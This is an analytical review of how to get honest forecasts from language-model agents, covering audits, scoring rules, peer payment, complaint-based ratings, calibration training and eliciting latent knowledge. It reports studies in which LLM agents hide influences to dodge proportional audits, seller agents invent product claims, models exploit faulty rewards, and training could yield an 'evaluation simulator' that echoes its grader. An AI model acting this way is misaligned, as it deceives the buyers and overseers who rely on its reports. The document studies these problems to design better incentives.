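| 20% | 5 | $3.74 | −$10 |
| 5% | 20 | $7.68 | −$40 |
| 1% | 100 | $17.29 | −$200 |

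At a 5% audit rate, an honest provider receives nothing for 19 reports in 20, and it owes $40 if the buyer audits an unlucky miss. The buyer could instead pay $1 for every report and add 20·(1 − e²) for the audited ones. This lowers the standard deviation of the payment to $6.32 but raises what the provider owes after the same miss to $59.

If an audit costs $10, auditing every forecast adds $10 to the buyer's cost per forecast, while auditing 5% adds an average of 50 cents. But the provider's pay varies more when the buyer audits fewer forecasts. This doesn't matter to a provider that cares only about its average pay, but one that dislikes risk will want more money or do less research, unless it sells enough forecasts to spread the risk. Over 1,000 forecasts with independent errors, an honest provider expects to earn $1,000, with a standard deviation of about $243 if the buyer audits 5%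 of them and $45 if the buyer audits them all.

A buyer that cannot collect fines can instead pay larger prizes, but only for audited reports. The earlier offer without fines paid 50 cents for choosing the right side of an even-odds question. With a 5% audit rate, the buyer would pay $10 for an audited report that chose the right side and nothing otherwise. The informed provider still expects to earn 35 cents per report.

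The guarantee covers only reports that have some chance of being audited. A buyer can't audit a forecast about 2040 in time to base payment on the result. The buyer could audit the same agent's forecasts about next month, but the agent can tell which questions will resolve soon and save its effort for those.

### Paying for agreement on the unaudited reports

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that a buyer can need more audits when paying for agreement on unaudited reports than when paying a fixed amount for them, even though paying for agreement might seem to make better use of the buyer's information. The main example is peer grading, in which students mark one another's work and teaching assistants can mark some of it again. The paper compares two schemes that both check each report with a fixed probability and, when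 they check one, reward the student for agreeing with the teaching assistant. For unchecked reports, the plain scheme pays a constant and the combined scheme pays for agreement with other students.

Their argument relies on clues that everyone can see without effort, such as an essay's length and formatting. Brand names are such clues in the translation example. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest testing costs 5 cents and earns an average of 8 cents per dollar. Two agents that follow the brands instead of testing earn 50 cents when scored against each other. If the brands are unrelated to speed, these agents earn nothing on average when scored against a trusted tester.

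Under the plain scheme, an agent gains from testing only through the checks. With $1 at stake in each check, the buyer must check at least 0.05/0.08 = 62.5% of reports. Under the combined scheme, honest agents earn 8 cents per report before costs whether or not the buyer checks, while agents that follow the brands earn 50 cents whenever it doesn't. If p is the share checked, honesty pays the group at least as well only if

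0.08 − 0.05 ≥ 0.50·(1 − p),

so the buyer must check at least 94%.

| At stake in each check | Checks needed, fixed pay for the rest | Checks needed, $1 rule for agreement on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 62.5% | 94% |
| $10 | 6.25% | 39% |

Gao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that if there were no checks and honest reports took no effort, the lazy equilibrium would still exist and pay everyone at least as well as the honest one. Then the combined scheme never needs fewer checks than the plain one. They show that this condition holds for every peer-payment method they knew of that works without prior knowledge of the probabilities and with as few as three agents. The plain scheme also gives a stronger guarantee, since it makes honesty a dominant strategy, while the combined one only makes it the most profitable equilibrium for the group. Gao and colleagues had already used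 the plain scheme in a large class over three years and report that it worked well.

The proof makes several assumptions that may not hold for a forecast buyer. It assumes that the free clue is the same for everyone and unrelated to quality, although the researchers say their results extend to less extreme cases. It also assumes that the trusted marks are unbiased, that the reward formula is fixed, and that the buyer doesn't care how much it pays out in total, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for money. The result also depends on the standard the combined scheme has to meet. If the buyer only needs honesty to be one equilibrium among several, the example requires no checks, because an agent whose peers are honest gains 8 cents from a 5-cent test.

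Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that a buyer can make the share of reports it must check as small as it likes by raising the stakes, so this share is a poor measure of a scheme's quality. In the example, raising the stake from $1 to $10 cuts the plain scheme's share from 62.5% to 6.25%. They also argue that the theorem's condition already assumes that payment for agreement is worthless, so it is unsurprising that adding such payment does not help.

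Peer-payment methods can be compared by how much the buyer must pay in total to obtain a given level of effort when no payment may be negative. A method's quality is then expressed as the share of tasks the buyer would have to check to motivate effort equally well. In one simulation, 50 agents labelled 500 items and were paid according to their rank. At an effort level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, rewarding matching answers did better than checking 60% of the tasks. Methods that reward surprising agreement or shared information did slightly worse than checking 50%. At low effort, all of these methods were equivalent to checking far fewer tasks, because the other agents' answers were mostly noise.

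These simulated agents always report what they observe, and when they work less, their answers become more random independently of one another. They never share a misleading clue. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such clues are common and could still be a strong objection to paying for agreement. This objection is especially relevant to AI agents, given the 0.906 correlation between errors in repeated runs of one model. Unless the buyer can confirm that its providers use different models, auditing randomly chosen reports and paying a fixed amount for the rest is safer.

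Another design keeps some of the savings from peer payment. In a 2015 proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues describe, the buyer arranges the agents in layers, checks only the top layer, and scores each lower layer against the one above it. If the checks keep the top layer honest, the next layer does best by being honest too, and so on down. This works only if each agent knows which layer it is in.

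### Choosing what to audit

If a buyer spends a small audit budget on the most alarming or most confident reports, providers have a reason to avoid making them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for explanations, not forecasts, in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They ask a language model a question and have it rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question influenced its answer. An auditor changes one part at a time, typically three times, and records how often the answer changes.

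The score for an audited rating is minus the squared gap between the rating and the measured share. If the part's true influence is v and the auditor makes n changes, the average squared gap for a rating r is

(r − v)² + v(1 − v)/n.

The second term is measurement noise, which adds to the loss even when the rating is honest. With a true influence of 0.5 and three changes, the average loss for an honest rating is 0.083 per audit. If the chance of an audit is proportional to the rating, a rating of zero is never audited and has no loss. The model therefore does better by hiding the influence, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper. If the auditor instead chooses parts at random, the average loss for a rating of zero is 0.333 per audit, so an honest rating is again the best choice.

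The researchers tested this with a simulated agent that calculates its most profitable report from measured influences. In a sample of 600 cases, when audits were in proportion to the report, the agent hid influences 39.7% of the time under the Brier and logarithmic rules and 26.1% of the time under the spherical rule. When audits were independent of the report, the agent was always truthful under every rule tested. When only a tenth of the audits were independent, it was truthful 98.4% of the time.

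The Brier figure may understate the problem. Across all 4,000 cases, the agent reported 36.9% of the parts as having no influence when they had some, and rated the other 63.1% truthfully. When the researchers added a bonus for each audited part that the agent rated above zero, it exaggerated 63.1% of the parts. The matching figures suggest these were the parts with no influence. If so, before the bonus was added, the agent had reported no influence for every part, and was truthful only about the parts that had none.

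Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a small share of audits at random, and a tenth was almost always enough in their simulation. Forecasts would probably need a larger share, because each audit usually reveals only one outcome. Suppose an agent forecasts whether each of many online services will fail today, and each has a 20% chance of failing. An honest forecast loses an average of 0.16 per audit, and a forecast of zero loses an average of 0.20. If the agent reports zero for everything, it faces only the random audits, so honest reporting has a lower average total loss only if more than 80% of the audits are random.

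A buyer who still wants to audit suspicious reports more often can divide each audited score by the probability of auditing that report. This is the same correction as dividing by ε, and it makes the expected payment independent of the audit rule. Every report must have some chance of being audited, and payments for audited reports that had only a small chance will be very large.

The researchers also had five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families choose among prepared reports, including a truthful one and one that hid everything by rating every part at zero. When a table showed the expected reward for each report, the models overwhelmingly chose the all-zero report under proportional audits and the truthful one under random audits. When they instead read a description of the audit rule and had to work out the best choice themselves, they adapted much less to the rule and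 chose the truthful report far less often than when the table favoured it.

The result with the table is weak evidence that models respond to audits. The prompt told them to choose the option with the highest reward shown, so they only had to find the largest number in a list. When models played repeated rounds and saw their scores, they hid more under proportional audits, as the theory predicts. The researchers treat this as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

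### Reputation from complaints

If audits are rare, a buyer that relies on fines has to make them very large. In the earlier auction, an honest winner that missed by 2 degrees owed $5.39. At a 5% audit rate it would owe about $108, which is its expected profit on 177 forecasts. Many operators would abandon the account instead of paying. A public rating gives operators a reason to keep their accounts, because they would lose future sales by leaving. If the platform cannot audit at all, it can base the rating on customer complaints.

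*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rating in a simulated marketplace built from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Language models acted as sellers and wrote product listings. Each seller saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, and could add other claims. The researchers counted an added claim as invented if the product's full record did not support it.

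Under competition, the sellers still invented attributes in 63 to 80% of listings, depending on the model, even when told to be honest. Changing the wording helped little, except for a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty. That warning lowered the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 81% and 72%.

However, the prompts that created the competition contradicted the request for honesty. One included the words "ONLY objective is to beat competitors on attractiveness", and another included "Ignore generic disclaimers". The rates therefore show which of two conflicting instructions the models followed, not how often they would lie if asked only to sell honestly. The result is still relevant to a buyer, because an operator who wants sales could easily write similar prompts.

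In the simulation, misled customers sometimes complain, and so do a few satisfied ones by mistake. The platform sees only the complaint rate D. It keeps a rating r between 0 and 1, which the seller sees as zero to five stars. After each round the rating becomes

r + ρ(1 − r) − P,

where ρ is the speed at which ratings recover and P is the penalty.

The simplest penalty is proportional to complaints, P = cD. This harms honest sellers because they also receive mistaken complaints. If mistaken complaints occur at rate q and ratings recover at rate ρ, an honest seller's rating settles at 1 − cq/ρ. With c = 3, q = 5% and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.7, or 3.5 stars out of 5. Lowering c would protect honest sellers, but it would also reduce the penalty for lying.

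Yang and colleagues propose the penalty

P = c(1 + λr)·max(0, D − τ).

The platform ignores complaints up to a tolerance band τ, set slightly above the usual rate of mistaken complaints. In the simulation τ is about 7.5%, so an honest seller with a 5% rate of mistaken complaints loses nothing. The platform can estimate the usual rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, if enough sellers are nearly honest.

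The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with high ratings. The researchers assume that customers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. They set λ to about 3.6, so the same excess of complaints brings a penalty about 4.6 times as large at a full rating as at a rating of zero. A real platform cannot work out λ from complaints alone, because it doesn't know which customers were misled.

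With the tolerance band, honest sellers kept 100% of their normal sales, compared with 91% under the flat penalty with c = 3 and 96% under three standard reputation rules. Without the band, the new penalty did worse than any of these, at 89%. The full formula also gave the best overall result for all four models on a measure combining harm to customers with honest sellers' lost sales.

A careful liar can exploit the band by keeping its complaint rate just below τ. If misled customers complain with probability d and the band is a fraction m above the rate of mistakes, the liar can get away with a fabrication level of

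m·q / (d − q).

With m = 0.5, q = 5% and d = 55%, at most 5% of an agent's added claims can be false. This limit rises sharply if misled customers complain almost as rarely as satisfied ones. Models told to exploit the band were bad at it, inventing 47 to 77% of their added claims and losing their ratings, though they still misled 24 to 35% of customers.

### Sellers with and without a reflection prompt

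The penalty protected customers partly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales, but on its own it barely changed what the sellers wrote. The researchers compared sellers that faced no penalty with sellers that faced the penalty and received a neutral note about reviewing their work. Both groups fabricated almost the same amount.

Fabrication fell when the software replaced the neutral note with a reflection prompt, shown only after a seller's rating had dropped. The prompt told the seller that its last change had hurt its rating and sales, and ended "Reverse that specific change this round." In one version, the prompt stayed in place for the rest of the run after the first drop. Compared with sellers given the neutral note and no penalty, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini. In another version,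 the prompt appeared only after a drop, and sellers went back to inventing attributes once their ratings recovered.

The researchers interpret this as self-interest, since the prompt never mentions honesty and sellers that faced no penalty kept lying. But the prompt also contains an instruction, and the neutral note didn't. A better comparison would have given sellers whose ratings had not fallen an equally direct order to reverse their last change. The experiment shows that a penalty can work through software that turns a lower rating into a specific instruction, but not that the models work out the connection themselves. When the researchers instead explained in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, many sellers gave this as a reason for correcting themselves, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50%.

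This software runs on the seller's side, so the platform would need operators to install it. They might agree to if it protects their sales, but the benefit depends on how often customers notice lies. In the experiment, a formula generated the complaints. In a separate test, other language models acting as buyers chose a listing with invented features over an honest one for the same product at least 80% of the time.

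### Applying reputation to forecasts

A customer who finds a leak in a product sold as waterproof has good reason to complain, but an honest 70% forecast should still miss 30% of the time. If customers complain after every miss, an honest agent that answers hard questions with 70% forecasts has a complaint rate of 30%, while one that answers easy questions with 95% forecasts has a rate of 5%. A tolerance band of 7.5% would penalize the first agent heavily and the second not at all, which would encourage operators to refuse hard questions. Ratings for forecasters would need to use proper scores, preferably compared with the scores of other forecasts on the same questions.

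Random audits could supply those scores, but building a rating from them takes time. Suppose an agent says 70% for events that actually happen 60% of the time. A platform needs about 140 forecasts with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest agent. If the platform audits 5% of forecasts, the agent would have sold about 2,800 by then. Its operator could also open a new account with a clean record, unless the platform charges for entry or gives new accounts less work.

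## Building and testing honesty in the model instead of paying for it

Payments, audits and ratings all act on the operator. None of the money reaches the model, which produces its answer from its weights, its prompt and any text it has retrieved. A buyer who pays $100 for a forecast will get the same quality as one who pays $1 if the operator runs the model with the same prompt and computing budget. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that developers should train honesty into the model, and that someone should test for it before anyone buys a forecast.

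Their case is strongest for unintended errors, because an overconfident model isn't hiding a better forecast that a larger fine would bring out. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require facts from several passages. When they rewarded only right answers, its calibration error was 0.37, meaning that its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 37 percentage points. The error was still 0.34 when they prompted the model to analyse its uncertainty first. Adding a scoring rule to the training reward cut the error to 0.03 and barely changed the share of right answers (62%, compared with 63%).

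### How a scoring rule trains a model

The model makes several attempts at a question, each ending in a probability. When the outcome is known, a program scores each attempt and compares the score with the average for that question. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose a model answers the same question twice, saying 90% in one attempt and 100% in the other, about a kind of event that happens 90% of the time. The reward is one minus the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If the event happens, the 90% answer gets a reward of 0.99 and the 100% answer gets 1, which is 0.005 above the average of the two. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are 0.19 and 0, so the 100% answer is 0.095 below the average. Over many such questions, the 100% answer averages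 0.005 below, so training moves the model towards 90%.

Training can undo this if the program divides each difference by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question, as many do. In the example, every difference then becomes plus or minus 1. The bolder attempt scores higher nine times in ten, so its difference averages plus 0.8, and training pushes the model towards certainty even though the scoring rule is strictly proper. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) report this effect in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the figure was 7.9%, though the model sometimes switched languages or wrote gibberish. Penalties for such output made it less common, but some garbled phrases remained.

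When a model chooses from a fixed list, the reward can be simpler. Let p_a be the probability that it chooses option a, and let c_a be 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward is c_a − p_a, the average change in the weights follows

Σ p_a(c_a − p_a)∇ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a)∇p_a = −½∇Σ (p_a − c_a)²,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. As *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out, this is half the step that would reduce the Brier score directly. If the reward were c_a alone, the model would do best to put all its probability on the likeliest option, and would become overconfident. A developer who already knows the right answers can skip the sampling and minimize the Brier score itself, as *ConfTuner* (2025) does for stated confidence levels from 0 to 100.

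A scoring rule can also reward a deliberately wrong answer when the model chooses both an answer and its confidence, as when it must name the next law to pass. This problem doesn't arise when the model only forecasts whether a given law will pass. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Under the Brier score alone, an honest report averages −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. Adding one point for a right answer raises the honest report's average to 0.36, which fixes the problem. The same bonus doesn't fix the logarithmic rule, under which the honest report still averages −0.07. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards avoid this problem and report that models exploit the faulty ones on some questions.

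### A reward is not a payment

A training reward may use the same formula as a payment contract, but it changes the model's weights, and once training ends, the model has to forecast well without it. A payment leaves the weights as they are and works through somebody who wants the money, usually the operator. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model responds to money offered in its prompt.

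Scoring forecasts in training removes several difficulties with payment. The developer needs no deposits, because it can give a forecast a score of −40 without collecting $40 from anyone. The model can't turn down a question on which it expects a loss. Very large penalties can still disrupt training. The forecasting start-up Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic rule, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the logarithmic rule but keeps every probability between 0.001 and 0.999, so no score can fall below about −6.9.

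The developer also needs outcomes only for the training questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) collects them live, in a daily cycle of forecasts, outcomes and updates. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) avoids the wait by training a model to forecast how fast a program will run, which a computer can measure at once. In principle, a buyer could then get an honest forecast about 2040 from a model trained on questions that resolved last month, whereas a payment based on the outcome would come too late to be useful. The buyer still has to trust that the training carries over to the new question.

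### What training has achieved

Three projects trained models to forecast using the Brier score as the reward. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software, each with news headlines from before the forecast date. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes the results of Mantic's training of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, each with research prepared by other agents. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model run its own searches while it trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions, so the reward shaped its research as well as its forecasts. Instead of using the Brier score, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic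 Forecasting*, had another model grade the searches and reasoning of a similar Qwen model, without using any outcomes.

| Study | Measure | Before training | After training | Others on the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Brier score | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1 0.202, market price 0.151 |
| Thinking Machines | Metaculus baseline score (higher is better) | 38.6 | 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro slightly lower |
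| Afifi and colleagues | Calibration error | 0.185 | 0.128 | four leading models all higher |
| Chai and colleagues | Brier score | 0.221 | 0.147 | GPT-5.5 0.205, human forecasters 0.134 |

Training improved every model, but some of these results are weaker than they look. Turtel and colleagues' final score combines seven runs of the model. On Mantic's test, a forecaster that did no research and always said 18.8%, the rate of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, almost half the trained model's score. Mantic's model also gained only 3 points from training when it worked without the prepared research and forecasting tools, compared with 7 when it had them.

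Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat Claude Opus 4.5 with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256, at about 1.1 cents a question instead of 24. That gap in scores is too small to rank two models on 265 questions. Training improved the model's calibration, but a buyer would have done slightly better by assuming 50% for every question, which scores 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded those whose market prices implied a nearly certain outcome, but the market price still scored 0.189.

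The researchers had hidden market prices from the models. When they showed them the prices, every model moved its forecast towards the market's, and none reliably beat the market. Seeing the price improved the trained model's Brier score by about 0.04, several times more than any gain they measured from training. A developer who leaves prices in the training data will therefore reward copying. The resulting model may be honest and well calibrated but do none of the research the buyer is paying for.

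Chai and colleagues avoided grading by outcomes because outcomes are slow and noisy. In 150 runs on 30 live questions, runs with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. This may show that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning, as the researchers argue, but it could also mean that the errors they counted didn't matter much. Their rubric grades each stage of the research from 0 to 1 on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes, and gives −1 to any stage with a serious fault, such as an invented fact.

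Most of their improvement came before they used the rubric. The untrained model's Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.193 when software let it condense its notes and start each new line of research with a clean context. Training it to imitate example runs lowered the score to 0.162. The rubric then lowered it to 0.147 with one training algorithm but only to 0.160 with another, on a test of 126 questions.

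Training can also make forecasts worse. *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting* describes how a developer trained OpenAI's o4-mini and entered it in a small Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025. The trained model averaged −0.7 points on yes-or-no questions, compared with 2.4 for a simpler baseline, but beat the baseline on numeric questions, 14.6 to 9.3. The developer warns that the sample was small.

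A buyer with an unusual question has more reason to worry about whether the training carries over. On six other sets of questions, Damani and colleagues' trained model had a calibration error of 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 for the model rewarded only for right answers and the 0.40 for the untrained one. Its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points.

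### Tests that need no outcome

A buyer can test some forecasts before any outcome is known, because probabilities must be consistent with each other. A law's chances of passing and failing must sum to one. The chance that the law passes and prices rise must equal the chance that the law passes multiplied by the chance that prices rise if the law passes. The second test is especially useful for conditional forecasts, which nobody can score if the condition isn't met.

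Suppose an agent gives the law a 60% chance of passing and prices a 50% chance of rising if it passes, but gives a 40% chance that both will happen. The first two forecasts imply 30%. If the agent will buy or sell contracts at its own probabilities, a trader can profit from the difference with three trades:

1. Sell the agent a contract for 40 cents that pays $1 if the law passes and prices rise.
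2. Buy a contract for 50 cents that pays $1 if prices rise after the law passes, with a refund if the law fails.
3. Buy half a contract on the law passing for 30 cents, which pays 50 cents if it passes.

| Trader's profit in cents | Law passes, prices rise | Law passes, prices don't rise | Law fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trade | −60 | +40 | +40 |
| Second trade | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Third trade | +20 | +20 | −30 |
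| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The trader makes 10 cents whatever happens, without needing to know anything about the law. The buyer of a forecast can use this guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent an agent is, without actually placing the trades.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) does this for a market that pays by the logarithmic rule. If an agent gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, the trader's guaranteed profit is

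−2·ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

This profit is zero when a and b sum to one. If the forecasts are 70% that the law will pass and 50% that it will fail, the trader earns 0.043 units by moving them to about 60% and 40%.

In a related test, Damani and colleagues generated several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on the kind of question used in training but often higher on other kinds, where calibration was also worse.

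An agent can pass all these tests with forecasts that are badly wrong. If it gives the law a 5% chance of passing and a 95% chance of failing, and adjusts its other forecasts to match, no trader can make a guaranteed profit from it, even if the law is almost certain to pass. An agent also passes if it gives every event a 50% chance, every pair of events a 25% chance and every conditional forecast 50%. Operators can also add software that adjusts the answers until they are consistent. The buyer can make this harder by asking related questions in separate sessions, under different accounts, but will still learn only that the forecasts don't contradict one another.

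### The argument that nobody can guarantee honesty by training

A buyer who wants forecasts of outcomes that can't be observed needs a model that stays honest when nobody can check its answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) argues that training based only on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee that honesty.

They call a fact latent if the people asking about it cannot observe it, so the training reward cannot depend on it directly. An answer is truthful if it matches the fact, and honest if it is the one the model considers most likely. A model that trusts a broken thermometer can therefore be honest without being truthful. They worry about getting an "evaluation simulator" instead, a model that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe.

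They prove two main results about models that earn the highest possible reward in training. The first is that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every such model is an evaluation simulator, because repeating those mistakes earns more reward than correcting them.

In the second, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. An honest model and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers to every training question and earn the same reward. If nothing else in the training method favors one over the other, it may produce either.

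This conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The second result is only that training may produce a simulator, with no estimate of how likely that is. A developer with good reason to think that training favours the honest model would avoid this problem. A developer who can inspect what the model represents internally might avoid it too, and the researchers suggest such inspection for future work. They also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and their proofs about what a capable model must believe require that its answers don't affect the world.

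Friedl and colleagues distinguish their problem from mechanism design and scoring rules. Mechanism design takes an agent's goals as given and sets up a particular situation so that telling the truth serves those goals, while Friedl and colleagues want training to give the agent goals that keep it honest when nothing depends on the answer. Scoring rules apply to a full set of probabilities, such as a 60% chance of sun and 40% of rain, while their model makes a single assertion, such as "the sun is shining".

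Their argument is weak for forecasts whose outcomes people later see. The model can't see tomorrow's temperature when it makes its forecast, but the developer can wait a day and base the reward on the actual temperature. Friedl and colleagues agree that when a reliable check follows every answer, the model does best to give its honest best guess. Random errors in the checks don't necessarily change this, but predictable errors can. For example, if a prediction market settles its questions using one news agency's reports, training on those questions teaches a model to forecast the reports, including the agency's regular mistakes.

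The argument does apply to readings from a sensor inside a volcano, causal forecasts and, for practical purposes, questions about 2040. Afifi and colleagues trained on questions that resolved within 7 to 90 days, so their results cannot show whether such a model would give its best estimate for 2040 or one that readers today would find plausible. The risk is more direct with Chai and colleagues' rubric, because a model that learns which mistakes the grader overlooks could earn high marks for poor reasoning. So far, the trained model has done better on real outcomes than the grading model did in the same test (0.147 against 0.174, where lower is better), so it has learned more than how to earn high marks.

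### An operator with nothing at stake

Supporters of payment can accept that training improves a model and still object that somebody has to choose which model to run and for how long. An operator paid a flat fee keeps any savings on computing. When Damani and colleagues told their trained model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its average output fell from 249 tokens to 113, and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Accuracy hardly changed, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. An operator paid by a scoring rule would have lost money by taking this shortcut, if the buyer had scaled the rule correctly.

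A test before purchase also covers only the model and settings that the operator submits. The operator can later substitute a cheaper model, and outside audits often miss small substitutions. The operator can also change the prompt. In the simulated marketplace, sellers told to be honest still invented product features when the same prompt told them to beat their competitors.

The best answer to this objection is to remove the operator. A buyer who can download a tested model can run it directly, choose how long it works and keep the prompt unchanged. Almost anyone can afford this at Afifi and colleagues' price of about a cent a question. But this doesn't help if the provider's advantage is private data, a search system it won't share or secret model weights, which may well be what the buyer is paying for.

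When a model still has an operator, payment can give the operator a reason to train it well. An operator that expects to be paid by a scoring rule can use the same rule as its training reward, so the buyer's rule still shapes the model. This makes mistakes in the rule more dangerous. For example, if the buyer replaces negative payments with zero, a provider can expect to earn more by exaggerating its precision. A model trained on that rule would learn to exaggerate, even if nobody at the operator intended to deceive the buyer.

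## Whether language-model agents respond to payment as the theory assumes

The proofs behind all these payment rules assume that the provider holds a belief, understands the rule and chooses the report and amount of work that maximise its expected payment. Supporters of training and testing doubt that a language model fits this description, which is the first disagreement among the four views. An operator may fit it but doesn't write the forecast. Researchers have tested models on each part of the description, though mostly with medical cases, puzzles and simulated markets, and never with real money.

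### Whether a model holds the belief it reports

A scoring rule can't bring out a model's belief if the model's stated probability is unconnected to anything else it does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this connection by asking models for a probability and then, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Two of the four tasks used real health data on heart disease and diabetes, and the other two used an expert's probability models of fever and infant crying. The researchers sampled 200 cases for each task and repeated each question five times. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings.

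If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill includes all its information about the patient, its diagnosis should add no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30% for each of 90 patients and diagnoses 30 of them as ill. If half of those 30 are ill, but only a fifth of the other 60 are, the diagnoses contain information that the probabilities left out.

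All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted the true diagnoses from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by 15% on average for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the others. The averages for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning are uncertain enough that the true improvement could be zero.

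Some of the gap may be noise rather than hidden information. When the same question was repeated, the models' probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A decision from a separate session is therefore a second noisy measurement, which would improve the prediction even if the model's reports left nothing out. A buyer could reduce this part of the gap by asking several times and averaging the answers.

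The researchers also checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, the result was uncertain in six, and Llama's decisions on fever violated the pattern. The strongest models therefore come fairly close to having the beliefs the theory requires. But Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated agent could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting. Models that did well on these tests also didn't reliably give probabilities that were consistent with one another.

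One version of the prompt stated that the answer would be scored by its squared error, or Brier score. The table compares how much this changed the answers with how much repeated answers ordinarily vary, in percentage points averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Variation without the announcement | Change after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 7.0 |
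| DeepSeek R1 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.7 | 21.8 |

The announcement made no visible difference to GPT-5's or DeepSeek's answers. Llama's answers changed much more. On diabetes, they moved by 25 points, when its repeated answers normally varied by 4. The comparison measures how far the answers moved, so it cannot show whether they became more honest.

It also cannot show whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek respond to payment. A model that maximises its score under a proper rule reports its belief, and so does an honest model that ignores the rule. Their reports would differ only under a rule that rewards lying. The researchers wrote a prompt with such a rule, in which the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. This is equivalent to the simple rule in the rain example, which rewards exaggeration. But their comparison of prompts covers only the Brier score.

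### Offering a model money to work harder

Economists measure how hard people work by giving them tedious tasks, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts. A neutral prompt asked it to be as accurate as possible. Two others added a bonus of $0.50 per correct answer, and two added a statement that there was no pay. One prompt in each pair also told the model that it was a human participant in an academic experiment.

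| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 68.5% |
| No pay | 68.1% |
| $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Human participant, no pay | 68.6% |
| Human participant, $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

Each average covers 3,680 answers, so the experiment would probably have detected a gain of 3 percentage points. Results for individual models and tasks mostly changed by no more than two answers in 20, and in no consistent direction.

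Models that reason before they answer can vary their effort by writing more or fewer tokens. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that models have no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed computation. Their experiment also gave models little opportunity to vary their effort. Where a model had an adjustable reasoning setting, the researchers set it to high. They also limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, and marked anything longer as wrong, so a model that responded to the bonus by thinking longer could have lost points. Four of the eight tasks were also so easy that average accuracy was already at least 90%. The researchers report accuracy for each prompt but not the number of tokens, which would have been a more direct measure of effort.

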